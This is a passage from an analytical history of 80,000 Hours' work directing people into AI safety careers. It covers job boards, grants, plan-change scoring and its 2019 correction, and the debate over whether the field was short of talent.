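Staff improved it after all. In 2018 they added more than 50 vacancies a month, and readers clicked through to employers' sites over 5,000 times a month. 80,000 Hours learned of people who had found jobs through the board at DeepMind, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and Open Philanthropy. Several employers also reported that a significant share of their applicants came from it. (Critics later objected to some of the AI companies on the board.)

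The job board interested staff because almost everyone who had made a large change until then had needed some personal contact, and a job board can reach thousands of people without using an adviser's time. But only one of the 39 people asked in 2018 named it as the main cause of their change, and someone ready to be hired by DeepMind has usually already done the hardest part of changing careers.

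### Reading lists, local groups and thesis topics

80,000 Hours could not provide every career service the movement needed, so it described the gaps so that other groups could fill them. Several of those groups were already giving people the same direction as 80,000 Hours.

Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, kept a reading list for people new to the subject. Her *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research* (2016) began with popular introductions and moved on to research papers, grouped by problem. One group covered learning what people value, and another covered agents that exploit flaws in their reward, like the one in the boat race. She left out adversarial examples, Catherine Olsson's subject at Google Brain, because they received more attention from researchers. For readers who wanted to do research, she linked to a set of career guidelines and to Leike's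 syllabus, which 80,000 Hours had published. 80,000 Hours still combines reading with personal advice. Its *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025) lists 67 resources and recommends applying to speak to an adviser.

Local effective altruism groups offered some of the personal contact that a website could not. One doctor, Cassidy, found 80,000 Hours' page on medical careers through a web search, moved into public health and started going to local events. The charity then advised her and connected her with the Future of Humanity Institute, where she worked on biological risks. People going into AI safety could take the same route.

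The Czech group went further and tried to influence what students researched. Its Effective Thesis project offered them dissertation topics and advice from EA organisations. David Janku and Jan Kulveit (2018) reported that 12 students had taken up topics after almost a year. The project had spent £5,400 and about 1,500 hours of work, or £450 and 125 hours per student.

Two of the students had finished by then. Both had written about AI safety and were looking for jobs in the field. They had also consulted 80,000 Hours and other EA organisations, so Janku and Kulveit could not tell how much the thesis had affected the students' plans.

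The list of topics did not work very well. Research organisations were often too busy to suggest topics, some topics were too hard for a master's or even a doctoral thesis, and students struggled to find supervisors for them. The project also had up to $10,000 a month in free Google ads, but these had not brought in any students. It switched to individual coaching, in which an adviser would suggest topics to fit the student's situation. This was closer to Leike's advice on choosing a thesis topic.

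### Paying for the change

Ziegler had enough savings to study for six weeks. A few grants became available for people who did not, or who wanted to try research on their own. In August 2017, *Funding for alignment research* (Christiano, 2017) offered about $120,000 for independent safety research. Christiano expected to pay $10,000 a month for one to twelve months, so the money would support one person for a year or several people for short projects. He asked for initial applications of less than a page.

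Other grants paid for learning. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) includes $23,000 for Stag Lynn to spend a year improving technical skills to become more useful in AI safety. A coach who thought someone should retrain could now suggest applying for a grant, but there was too little money for this to be a normal route.

Open Philanthropy offered much more to people who had reached a PhD programme. In 2018 it announced about $1.245 million over five years for seven students, chosen from more than 180 applicants (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, 2018). The next year it recommended about $2.325 million for eight students, chosen from more than 175 (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, 2019). About one applicant in 24 succeeded across the two years. By 2021, fellows received a stipend of $40,000 a year plus tuition and fees, for up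 to five years (Bergal, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2021).

The fellows were free to decide which research would most improve the long-term effects of AI. Open Philanthropy also planned to bring them together once or twice a year, because it wanted a community of researchers who trusted one another and argued about these questions. Its later guidance for applicants suggested topics such as teaching AI systems goals too complex to write down, making them reliable in unfamiliar situations, and understanding how they work internally.

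Open Philanthropy funded the fellowship and was also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. Daniel Dewey, who investigated the fellowship grants, had advised Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours AI profile.

But the first fellows had more experience in AI than a typical reader of a career guide. Noam Brown had already built Libratus, the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison had been a founding member of DeepMind's AlphaGo project. According to Leike, people like them already had the skills for safety research. The fellowship was a way to interest them in it.

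## How many people followed the advice?

In December 2017, 80,000 Hours reported that over 15 people were at graduate school aiming to do technical AI safety research because of the charity. Some had places in leading groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI. One had published a safety paper, and three others were working on papers. Five more people had turned towards AI policy or strategy, two of them from government jobs.

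In its career review of AI safety research, the charity gave a much larger figure, saying that its staff had advised over 100 people on this path and that several already worked at places such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. A bibliography on the EA Forum dates the review to October 2021, and 80,000 Hours gave the same figure in a Japanese version that November, so the figure covers up to four more years than the count of graduate students. It also counts people who had a conversation with the charity, presumably including some who then decided against safety research.

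In October 2016, 80,000 Hours began asking people who reported a change of plan which problems they now intended to work on. Its *End of year update on plan changes* (2016) reports that 26% of the 415 who answered, or about 108 people, chose risks from AI, though respondents could choose several problems. Staff had also sorted the 32 largest changes of 2015 and 2016 by destination. Only two people had gone into AI safety research and one into graduate study in machine learning, while half had gone to work for EA organisations.

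When 108 people were planning to work on the problem, staff knew of three who had made a large move towards the technical research. Some of the 108 were probably thinking of policy work or donations, and others needed more time. Staff switched to one-to-one coaching in 2017 and must have learned of most of the 15 graduate students that year.

### How staff rated a change of plan

80,000 Hours could count a plan change as soon as someone reported a new intention. From October 2015, staff also rated each change by how much good they expected it to add, compared with what the person would have done without 80,000 Hours.

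A rating of 1 was roughly equivalent to one more typical member of Giving What We Can, and about a quarter of the people with this rating had simply taken its pledge. A student starting graduate school to work on AI safety would often get a 10. For a 100, staff normally wanted evidence that the person had followed through, for example by becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI. Staff aimed to value ten changes at one rating the same as one change at the next rating up.

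The ratings of 100 and 1,000 were new at the end of 2017. In 2018 staff dropped a rating of 0.1, which had covered half of all the changes they had recorded, and began formally recording cases in which they had made somebody's career worse. 80,000 Hours (2019) published these totals for all causes together:

| Rating | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
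| 1 | 13 | 57 | 144 | 653 | 632 | 487 | 1,986 |
| 10 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 50 | 38 | 133 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Downgraded from 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −7 | −9 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

All the changes rated 100, and most of those rated 10, were to work on catastrophic risks or to "meta" work such as building effective altruism. AI safety research was one of several destinations, and fewer people switched to it in 2018 because staff had raised their standard for recommending it.

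The table counts ratings, and some people received more than one. A person whom staff rated 1 in 2014 and upgraded to 10 in 2015 appears in both rows. This was common, since 69% of the changes rated 10 in 2017 had previously been rated 1. The 2,140 ratings in the first four rows therefore represent fewer than 2,140 changed careers.

Few of the people who got individual advice had reached the higher ratings by the end of 2018. From 2014 to 2018, leaving out the first half of 2017, 80,000 Hours advised 764 people about all kinds of careers. By then, staff had linked nine changes rated 100 to that advice, or one for every 85 people. They expected more to follow, because it took an average of 1.2 years to go from an advising call to a rating of 100.

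### Adding up the points

Staff combined the ratings into a single score, which they called impact-adjusted significant plan changes, or IASPC points. A change rated 10 is worth 10 points, and so on. For 2018 the table gives:

487 + (38 × 10) + (10 × 100) − (7 × 10) − 4 = 1,793

The published total was 1,713, which is 80 points lower. Most or all of the difference comes from upgrades. When staff raised somebody from 10 to 100, they added only 90 points, because they had already counted 10 in an earlier year. Raising somebody from 1 to 10 added 9. Six upgrades of the first kind and 20 of the second would account for the 80 points, but so would other combinations. A downgrade can also subtract fewer than 10 points if the person keeps a rating of 1.

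Ten people accounted for more than half of the 2018 points. Staff assigned points to the year in which they learned of a change or revised its rating, so many of the 2018 points came from work staff had done earlier.

The total for a given year varies widely between reports. The next table compares the points in the November 2016 update, the December 2017 review and the December 2018 review. The last column uses weights that staff thought more accurate, which give the four positive ratings 0.7, 10, 150 and 2,000 points.

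| Year | 2016 update | 2017 review, old scale | 2018 review | 2018 review, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 125 | 102 | 93 | 89 |
| 2014 | 149 | 168 | 266 | 299 |
| 2015 | 320 | 263 | 614 | 771 |
| 2016 | 911 (to November) | 922 | 1,084 | 888 |
| 2017 | | 1,205 | 2,211 | 3,072 |
| 2018 | | | 1,713 | 2,068 |

The 2017 review also gave a rough total of 2,400 for that year, using the higher ratings. It listed three new changes rated 100 in 2017, while the 2018 review lists two. These revisions were legitimate, since staff had learned more about people, corrected old ratings and changed the scale. Growth from 2016 to 2017 was 31%, 104% or 246%, depending on the column, even though all three figures describe much the same group of people.

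The apparent decline in 2018 is just as unreliable. Points fell by 23%, but they would have risen by 31% without the one change that staff had rated 1,000 the year before. Staff also thought they had become stricter about giving a 10, which probably lowered the 2018 count by around 20%. They took several prominent survey forms off the website, and the number of people who filled in an impact survey fell from 6,680 to 3,909. Some of the drop in changes rated 1 is therefore due to fewer people being surveyed.

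### Would they have changed anyway?

Staff began assessing each plan change with the person's own account of why they had changed. For the highest ratings, staff also interviewed the person, wrote a case study and usually asked relevant organisations or donors how much the change was worth. They lowered a rating if they thought the person might have made the same move anyway. This adjustment could be less than 20% or more than 80%, so the ratings depended a good deal on staff's judgement of what would otherwise have happened, which nobody could observe.

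Two published cases differ in how much the advice changed a career. Cullen, a law student at Harvard, was already interested in effective altruism but planned to earn to give in corporate law, or to work on environmental or prison law. In 2017 Peter McIntyre suggested AI policy and made some introductions. Cullen did an internship and was then offered a job by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Cullen and 80,000 Hours both thought this path would have been quite unlikely without that help. Michael Page was a lawyer earning to give, and left after reading the charity's article on talent gaps. He later advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. He estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought him into this kind of work two years early.

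Both count as plan changes, but Page's is a speed-up, a change the person would have made later anyway. A calculation in 80,000 Hours' 2017 review shows how much this matters. Staff had recorded over 3,200 plan changes, mostly by people with more than 30 years of work ahead of them. At 30 years each, that makes 96,000 years of changed careers, about 5,000 times the 19 years core staff had worked. If the charity had only brought each change forward by two years, the total would fall to 6,400 years, or 336 times the staff's working time. Counting only the hundred changes then rated 10 or higher, still at two years each, would reduce it to 200 years, or 11 times.

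The same arithmetic applies to the graduate students in AI safety. If 80,000 Hours had brought in 15 people who would never otherwise have entered the field, it could claim credit for 450 years of research, assuming they each stayed for 30 years, but only 30 years in total if they would all have entered two years later without its help.

Credit is also hard to assign when several organisations help the same person. 80,000 Hours gave the example of a person getting 49 hours of help from one organisation and one hour from another. If the person needed both, the change would not have happened without each organisation's help, so both can claim the whole benefit. If either organisation's help would have been enough, neither can claim any. Staff knew that this rule gave too much credit in the first case and too little in the second, but they had found no better one.

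The same could happen in AI safety. If each group that advised the first two Effective Thesis graduates had kept its own tally of career changes, each could have counted the same two people.

Some people also didn't do what they had planned. At the end of 2017, staff estimated that 30% of the people with recent large changes had not yet passed a milestone such as getting a place on a graduate programme. Most of these had applied and were waiting. Another 30% had passed a milestone but were still training, and 40% had started contributing, for instance by publishing research. The year before, 72% had been contributing. The share fell largely because more people were turning to research careers, which take years to produce anything. The charity's results therefore became more speculative as more people followed its advice on AI.

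Staff allowed for this to some extent. They tended to rate an unproven change lower than they thought it was worth, and raised the rating later if the person did well. They also checked up on people, and in 2018 they downgraded seven changes they had previously rated 10. In a smaller share of that year's changes, the person had yet to reach a first milestone.

Harm is hardest to count, because people who regret taking advice have little reason to keep in touch with the adviser. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours staff had recorded five negative changes and thought they had missed others. The organisation later described a case from before 2019 in which an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The advisee published the research to advance their career and came to regret it, fearing that it might help others develop dangerous technology.

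### Putting a price on a plan change

In 2017 staff also estimated the value of plan changes in "donor dollars". The value of a change was the extra money the charity's donors would have had to give to the next best place, such as a fund for long-term causes, to make up for the change not happening. The estimate was supposed to allow for the chance that the person would have changed plans anyway, the chance that they would drop out, the value of what they gave up, and the lower value of help that comes later.

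Staff estimated the value of each of their ten best changes separately, and in most cases asked at least two outsiders to do the same. They relied heavily on the values that leaders in effective altruism had put on hires in the survey behind the priority paths. They used averages for the other changes.

| Plan changes | Estimated value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The most valuable one | $20.0 million | 36% |
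| The next nine | $15.2 million | 27% |
| 90 others rated 10 or higher | $9.0 million | 16% |
| About 1,500 rated 1 | $10.5 million | 19% |
| About 1,600 rated 0.1 | $1.1 million | 2% |
| Total | $55.8 million | 100% |

One person accounts for over a third of the total. Staff valued that person's change at $20 million, with an 80% range from $700,000 to $60 million. They thought that a year earlier they would have valued it at about $3 million. They did not name the person or the problem in the list, so readers cannot tell whether the change involved AI.

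The other ranges were just as wide. Staff's best guess for the second most valuable change was $3 million, with a range from −$300,000 to $20 million. For five of the top ten, the low end was zero or negative, so staff saw a real chance that the change had done no good or some harm. Only 29% of the value of the top ten came from work or donations that had already happened. At the other end of the scale, the average of $7,000 for a change rated 1 came from a random sample of ten people, which was used to represent 1,500.

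The errors in these ten uncertain estimates were probably related, so the estimates are less informative together than they would be if their errors were independent and partly cancelled out. If the leaders in the survey had overstated how badly they needed staff, most of the top ten would be too high. 80,000 Hours warned that the results were useful only to people who broadly agreed with it about which problems mattered and how badly those problems needed more people.

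The charity compared the $55.8 million with total costs of $5.8 million, a ratio of 9.6. Without the most valuable change, the ratio is 6.2. If everything that remains is worth half as much as staff thought, it is 3.1. So the conclusion that the charity was worth its cost survives some fairly harsh treatment, provided that the dollar values mean anything at all. (About two-thirds of the cost was the estimated value of work that staff could have done elsewhere. Most of that came from the same survey, so if its figures were too high, the costs were too high as well.)

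Staff tried to support the estimate in other ways. They thought 80,000 Hours was responsible for 5–15% of the membership of effective altruism and that the movement was worth over $1 billion, which would make their share $50–150 million. But their range for the movement's value was $100 million to $10 billion, so the charity's share could be anything from $5 million to $1.5 billion.

The number of donation pledges is a more reliable figure, though it has little to do with AI. By the end of 2017, 318 people had taken the Giving What We Can pledge and said they probably would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. If each gave an extra $20,000, a cautious estimate, they would give $6.4 million in total, slightly more than 80,000 Hours' total costs. Someone who gives no weight to the career changes could therefore still think 80,000 Hours had paid for itself, provided those people kept their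 pledge.

The 2018 review relied less on such sums. Donors and researchers typically valued getting someone into a role rated 100 several years sooner at $1–3 million, but 80,000 Hours acknowledged significant reasons this method might overstate its impact and encouraged donors to judge for themselves. It reported spending $45,000 and 0.45 years of staff time for every 100 points. The $45,000 looks slightly too low, because the charity had spent $3.2 million and recorded about 6,000 points, or about $53,000 per 100 points.

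### The 2019 correction

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that 80,000 Hours' 2018 review had overstated the charity's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. She had contacted some of the people behind the top changes and asked them in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some gave it a significantly smaller role than the charity had claimed.

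Staff then reviewed their records and found that five of the about 20 career changes they had rated 100 or higher did not meet the new standard. 80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found in 2019 and said it had been "overly credulous about how easy it is to cause career changes". It had especially overestimated its effect on people who already had ties to effective altruism, because friends and other groups in the movement often help people change careers.

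Staff had also miscounted speed-ups, because they had not properly subtracted what people lose by entering AI safety early. Someone who enters two years early gives up whatever they would have learned in those two years, so they may be less useful at first.

Cotra worked for the charity's largest funder, so this was not a fully independent audit. But a funder has good reason to check whether it is paying for changes that would have happened anyway, and the result reflected badly on both organisations. The audit is the best available evidence on how far to trust the plan change figures.

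This doesn't mean every count should be halved, because Cotra looked at some of the top-rated changes, across all causes, and the graduate students in AI safety were mostly rated lower. Most of those who switched in 2017 had not been active in effective altruism, so the movement was perhaps less likely to have led them to switch without the charity's help. However, staff had investigated the lower ratings less thoroughly than the top ones.

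The charity stopped using IASPC points and spent about a year of one person's time designing two replacements. One was a deeper investigation of the most valuable plan changes, and the other was a set of fixed criteria that staff could apply quickly and consistently to a larger number. 80,000 Hours (2020) published a review with a seven-page summary of what it now thought about its past impact.

For 2020, Todd (2021) reported 11 more top changes and 188 changes under the fixed criteria in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*. The 11 is a net figure because staff added 12 and removed one after reassessing it. Neither number can be added to the older ratings.

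Todd also concluded that 2018 and 2019 had each produced fewer changes than 2017, despite the higher budget. His leading explanation was that the website's audience had grown so fast from 2015 to 2017 that the charity reached many receptive people for the first time, which it could not repeat. If he was right, the growth of 2017 was a poor guide to how many more people the same advice on AI could recruit.

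### What people in the movement said

Surveys run by other people offer a partial check. In the 2017 EA Survey of the movement's members, 94 respondents (7.2%) said they had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours. In a poll on the movement's Facebook group, the figure was 13%.

80,000 Hours quoted the 2018 survey, in which the share of new members who first heard of effective altruism through the charity rose from 9% in 2016 to 13% in 2017 and 25% in 2018. By then it was the largest single source of new members, although only 8% of the whole sample had first heard of effective altruism that way. It was also the factor that people mentioned most often when asked what had got them involved. But only 2 of 29 established leaders said that 80,000 Hours had helped to get them involved.

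These answers show that the charity reached many of the people most likely to hear the arguments about AI. But the answers are about joining the effective altruism movement, and most of its members do not work on AI safety.

The answers also depend on what is asked. In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked people whose career plan changes were rated 1 whether it had got them involved in effective altruism. Of the 70 active members who answered, 13 said it was the main reason, 25 said it had made their involvement more likely, and 32 said it had played no part, though all 70 had told the charity that it had changed their career plans. Whether a person credits 80,000 Hours with a job in AI safety could easily depend on whether the survey asks about the job or about how they first became interested.

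Some of 80,000 Hours' influence came from misunderstandings of its views. In early 2020 Brenton Mayer, one of its staff, informally polled several highly engaged members of the movement about the charity's views and compared their answers with what staff actually thought. The members believed that 80,000 Hours valued careers in AI, relative to its other long-term priorities, two to five times more highly than it did. They also thought it wanted about twice as much of the movement's labour to go into AI as it actually wanted. A reader who chose machine learning on this basis was following the advice as people in the movement understood it, and staff would learn of that only if the reader told them.

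### What share of the field could it have been?

When scoring the problem, Robert Wiblin used an estimate that about 100 people worked on AI safety in 2017. If the 15 or so graduate students are added to those 100, the students make up 13% of the total. Cotra's correction would reduce the students to seven or eight, or about 7%. Only one of the original 15 or so had published a safety paper, so students already producing research made up closer to 1%.

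The charity's share may have been larger than 13% among people in training, depending on how many other students were heading for safety research because of Nick Bostrom's book, a supervisor or a friend. If there were 50 others, the charity's students would have made up nearly a quarter of those in training.

The field had grown by late 2021, but it is uncertain by how much. According to the charity's current guide, about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, though Wiblin may have defined the field differently. Steady growth between the two estimates would put the field at roughly 300 people in 2021. Staff said that several of the 100 people they had advised on safety research were working at the leading centres. If "several" means five to ten, they made up 2–3% of the field, not counting those who were still studying or had jobs elsewhere. If all 100 had joined the field, they would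 have made up a third of it.

It seems a reasonable guess that 5–15% of the people who were in technical safety research by the end of 2019 entered it, or entered it noticeably sooner, because of 80,000 Hours. The proportion who had read its articles or listened to its podcast was surely much higher. The guess could be too high, because the plan change figures include people who would have entered the field anyway, or too low, because they leave out anyone who read the profile on AI, applied for a PhD and never filled in a survey.

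## Was the field short of people, and what happened to those it turned away?

Dario Amodei and Jan Leike both told 80,000 Hours that their safety teams could not find enough suitable people. At about the same time, some very able people who wanted to work on the charity's top problems applied for job after job and got no offers. A team that needs one rare kind of researcher may reject nearly everyone who applies and still be short of people. But many readers who heard about the shortage assumed that people like them were needed.

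### The case for a talent gap

80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) is the fullest early statement of the argument. It defines a cause as constrained by a type of talent if adding a paid worker with that talent would achieve much more than donating the amount of their salary. A cause can therefore badly need one kind of specialist and have no use for other talented people.

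AI safety research was one of the examples. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had recently raised large academic grants and might not be able to fill all their posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million for the field, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it thought was enough to fund the remaining good proposals. Other rich donors, including billionaires, wanted to fund safety researchers but thought there were too few good ones. Higher salaries would not help much, because the skills took years to learn and few people were interested in the work.

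This is good evidence that money was not the main limit in 2015, since a funder with billions to spend stopped at $1 million. It is weaker evidence that jobs were available, because a donor's money can pay for jobs only once somebody sets up a team and agrees to manage it. 80,000 Hours also mentioned funders who doubted that the research could succeed at all and wanted to see progress first, which few new graduates could demonstrate.

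### Three surveys of employers

80,000 Hours first tried to measure the shortage in August 2016, when it surveyed 16 EA organisations. It asked each one how large a donation it would have valued as much as hiring its latest recruit. *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) reports that the twelve that answered gave an average of $505,000, but the question did not specify whether this was a single donation or an annual one. 80,000 Hours later changed the figure to a range of $126,000 to $505,000. The lower number spreads a single donation over four years, a typical stay in a job for someone in their late twenties.

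The second survey had 38 respondents, most of whom answered at a meeting of EA leaders in Oakland, California, in August 2017. They had to imagine that a typical recent hire had been unavailable, to them or anyone else, for a further three years, and say how much money would make up for the loss (80,000 Hours, *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*, 2017). In 2018, 80,000 Hours staff put a very similar question to 37 people, mostly at that year's meeting, and published the answers in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018).

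| Survey | Hire | Answers | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Most recent | 12 | $505,000 | $307,000 |
| 2017 | Senior, for three years | 24 | $7.6 million ($3.6 million without one outlier) | $1.0 million |
| 2017 | Junior, for three years | 23 | $1.2 million | $250,000 |
| 2018 | Senior, for three years | 27 | $7.4 million | $3.0 million |
| 2018 | Junior, for three years | 26 | $1.05 million | $450,000 |

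A few very high answers pulled up the averages. 80,000 Hours valued a year of its own staff's time at $528,000, using the 2017 averages without the outlier. The same calculation with the medians gives about $139,000. The answers were also unstable. The median for a senior hire tripled from 2017 to 2018, although 80,000 Hours called the two years' results very similar.

Answers to other questions also suggested that organisations were held back more by a lack of talent than by a lack of funding. In 2018, respondents rated the talent constraint at 2.8 out of 4 and the funding constraint at 1.5. The year before, they had expected to do 36% more good on average with twice as much funding, and 48% more with a talent pool twice as large. That difference is real but much smaller than the dollar figures suggest. But in 2016, managers had spent slightly more of their time on fundraising (12%) than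 on hiring (9%), which is odd if hiring was the bigger problem. 80,000 Hours suggested that managers might have thought the right candidates did not exist, or might have been putting too little effort into finding them.

The respondents were hardly neutral, since they were estimating the value of their own organisations' work. Three respondents in each of the last two surveys worked at 80,000 Hours. One 2017 respondent commented under 80,000 Hours' announcement of the results that they were not sure how well the sample represented the movement's leaders.

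Very little of this was about AI safety research. The typical senior hire in 2018 was a director of operations, a director of research or a chief executive, and the typical junior hire was a research assistant, events organiser, administrator or web developer. MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI had one respondent each. Eleven respondents said their own organisation would need more machine learning or AI expertise over the next five years, while 20 named operations and 20 named management.

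One question did concern the job 80,000 Hours was training people for. Staff asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, and the middle 80% ran from $350,000 to $8.2 million. But the question assumed a person already good enough to get the job, so readers who did not know whether they would ever be that good learned only that success would be valuable.

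80,000 Hours also asked how long respondents would wait to get two good hires instead of one now. The median answer was two years, which implies a discount rate of 41% a year. At that rate, someone who did a five-year PhD first would have to be nearly six times as valuable afterwards to justify the delay. This figure is not a good reason to skip a PhD, because some respondents had little use for a second person with the same skills and so were partly answering a different question. Staff warned strongly against relying on the results.

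In May 2019, 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* discussed problems with the dollar values that organisations had put on their hires. It said mistakes were probably pushing the figures up, since most people seemed to have answered after a couple of minutes' thought and could easily have forgotten that losing an employee also frees a manager's time. It added that an organisation that can raise money whenever it likes may demand a huge donation to make up for losing a hire simply because it has little use for more money. It concluded that nobody should base a career decision on the exact figures.

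### One post and a hundred applicants

Even if the figures were right, they would not imply many vacancies. Suppose a research group has one post and 100 applicants. The best applicant would do work worth $500,000 a year, the second best $200,000, and everyone else $150,000 or less. Whoever gets the job would cost $60,000 in salary and use $100,000 worth of a manager's time.

| Applicant | Value of work | Salary and management | Net gain per year |
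|---|---|---|---|
| Best | $500,000 | $160,000 | $340,000 |
| Second best | $200,000 | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| Third best | $150,000 | $160,000 | −$10,000 |

The group hires the best applicant. If it later had to do without her for three years and left the post empty, it would lose $1.02 million. If the runner-up could replace her immediately, the group would still lose $900,000. Its manager could honestly say in a survey that a recent hire was worth about a million dollars.

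Yet the group has little reason to create a second post. The runner-up would add only $40,000 a year, so if another round of hiring took $100,000 of senior staff time, the group would need two and a half years to recover it. Hiring anyone below the runner-up would leave the group worse off. The group can therefore value its last hire at a million dollars and still reject the other 99 people without advertising another post.

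A smaller gap in output between candidates can still make a large difference once the cost of management is counted. In an example from 80,000 Hours, three candidates produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each needs $100,000 of management. The first produces only 36% more than the second but adds five times as much after that cost, and the third adds nothing.

Groups often can't tell which applicant is best, though this argument assumes they can. Open Philanthropy put candidates for research analyst jobs through a long application process in 2018, and in most cases still did not know who would be a good fit until about two months into a trial in its offices. If employers are that uncertain, some of the people they reject are probably as good as the people they hire. The best applicant may be much better than the second best, but hard to identify when the employer has to choose.

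### Twenty applications

The best-known account by a rejected applicant is *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, posted on the EA Forum in early 2019. The author, who used a pseudonym, had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers. In 12 months they applied for 20 positions and got no offers. They withdrew from three. Among the other 17, one employer decided to hire nobody and another never replied.

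The 20 applications took about 300 hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work. One, for a research programme at Oxford, took 50 hours. Four of the 20 employers paid for some of the author's time. The author found repeated rejection hard to bear, partly because people in the movement had told them that it badly needed people and that money was no longer scarce, which made earning to give seem pointless too. After 20 applications, the need for people seemed to have meant "capable people. Not you," though the author knew that nobody had said so. They thought they would have chosen applications more carefully and started looking at other careers sooner if they had known how competitive the jobs were.

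80,000 Hours, writing about talent gaps, put the usual acceptance rate at between 1% and 10%. If each of the 17 applications had a 5% chance of success, the chance of getting no offers would be 42%. It would be 17% if each had a 10% chance, and 84% if each had a 1% chance. These figures treat the applications as independent, but employers tend to notice the same weaknesses, which makes long runs of failure more common. A strong candidate could easily have received no offers either. The author knew several others who had come in the top 5% of their course at a competitive university, or in a competitive subject, and had failed with at least five applications each.

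The 20 jobs were mostly in operations, grantmaking, biosecurity and general research, and none was in technical AI safety research. The account therefore can't show that a machine learning graduate would have had the same experience.

One commenter on the post spent 175 hours studying machine learning, a little under the 200 hours Catherine Olsson recommended in her engineering guide. They applied to the OpenAI Fellows programme, which took more than six months to reject them and encouraged them to try again within a year. The commenter still considered the study worthwhile, and got a place on the Future of Humanity Institute's research scholars programme. They also pointed out that they had begun with more than $10,000 in savings and could have moved back in with their parents. They thought organisations' hiring practices were losing people who had neither savings nor parents they could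 live with.

### Who was going to manage them?

Some people concluded that the movement had enough talent but could not put it to use. *EA is vetting-constrained*, a forum post from March 2019, argues that there were billions of dollars available, many capable people looking for work, and at least 10 to 20 young organisations that wanted the money to hire them. Grantmakers had too few staff to tell which of these organisations were good, so they gave to established ones. One start-up approached four grantmakers. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and had still not replied.

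The manager of the EA Meta Fund, which paid for work such as movement building, disagreed about that area. The fund had received fewer applications than expected, financed about a quarter of them, and had time to review more. The manager thought people needed mentoring and encouragement to start projects. A year later the fund was still getting only about 12 applications a round. This is a good answer for movement building, but the manager said other areas were different, and neither side had figures for AI safety.

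In *What to do with people?*, Kulveit (2019) discussed a related problem that the grantmaker Nick Beckstead had described on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Beckstead said the movement had no way to use large numbers of people, unlike Teach for America, which had found work that many talented people could do after some training. AI safety research was far from being able to do this, with teams as small as OpenAI's.

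Employers' comments on the surveys had hinted at a shortage of experienced people to manage and train newcomers. In 2016, one told 80,000 Hours that the movement needed managers and experienced generalists more than it needed competent young people still building their careers. In 2017, another thought the difficulty was "coming to trust and train people" and that enough people could eventually do the work. In 2018, a third asked for senior people to mentor junior ones.

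If they were right, the shortage of experienced researchers was causing the surplus of newcomers. Suppose one experienced researcher can supervise three newcomers. Hiring another experienced researcher then makes room for three junior posts, while training another newcomer makes room for none. This partly justifies sending people to do PhDs, because a PhD is the usual training for research leaders. But a student who started in 2017 would not lead a team for years, and in the meantime 80,000 Hours was adding to the number of people who needed supervision.

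### What 80,000 Hours said in reply

In November 2018, 80,000 Hours tried to clear up the confusion with *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*. It said that fields are short of specific skills and rarely of talent in general. Work on AI needed machine learning researchers who understood safety, especially those who could define new lines of research. It also needed people who could run a small non-profit or academic institute, researchers who could clarify questions that nobody had yet framed properly, and policy experts able to get influential government jobs.

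More specific needs are harder to meet, so a talent gap may be evidence that most people can't easily contribute. Many readers had taken the phrase to mean nearly the opposite. If a typical employer accepts 1–10% of applicants, one that is three times as keen to hire will accept 3–30% and still reject most of them.

80,000 Hours added that shortages can disappear quickly. Some jobs that had been hard to fill a couple of years earlier now attracted so many good applicants that employers could not choose between the best of them. This makes it hard to plan a long training, because employers usually talk about what they need over the next year or so, while someone starting a PhD needs to know what will be scarce five to twenty years later.

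The clarification was sensible, but it came three years after the original argument, when the German applicant's year of rejections was mostly over. Staff had recognised part of the danger earlier, warning in a 2017 annual review that steering people towards overly competitive options could burn them out. Donors were more likely than applicants to read that review.

80,000 Hours advised readers to have something to fall back on. They should test their fit in small ways, apply for other kinds of jobs at the same time, and "probably don't quit your job or bet the farm". It estimated in 2019 that about 20 EA organisations together had only 20 to 40 openings a year, fewer than one large consulting firm had. It recommended jobs that would also be useful elsewhere, such as think tank research, which can lead to policy work as well as to an EA organisation. Staff did not want to put everybody off,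 though, because they sometimes met people who had almost not applied and then got the job.

This advice was easier to follow in AI safety than in most of the movement, because people with machine learning degrees could fall back on jobs in industry. The German applicant could fall back on medicine, but someone who had spent several years organising a local EA group had less to show an ordinary employer. For people aiming at AI safety, the more serious risk came earlier, when they could spend a year or two trying to qualify for a PhD programme and not get in.

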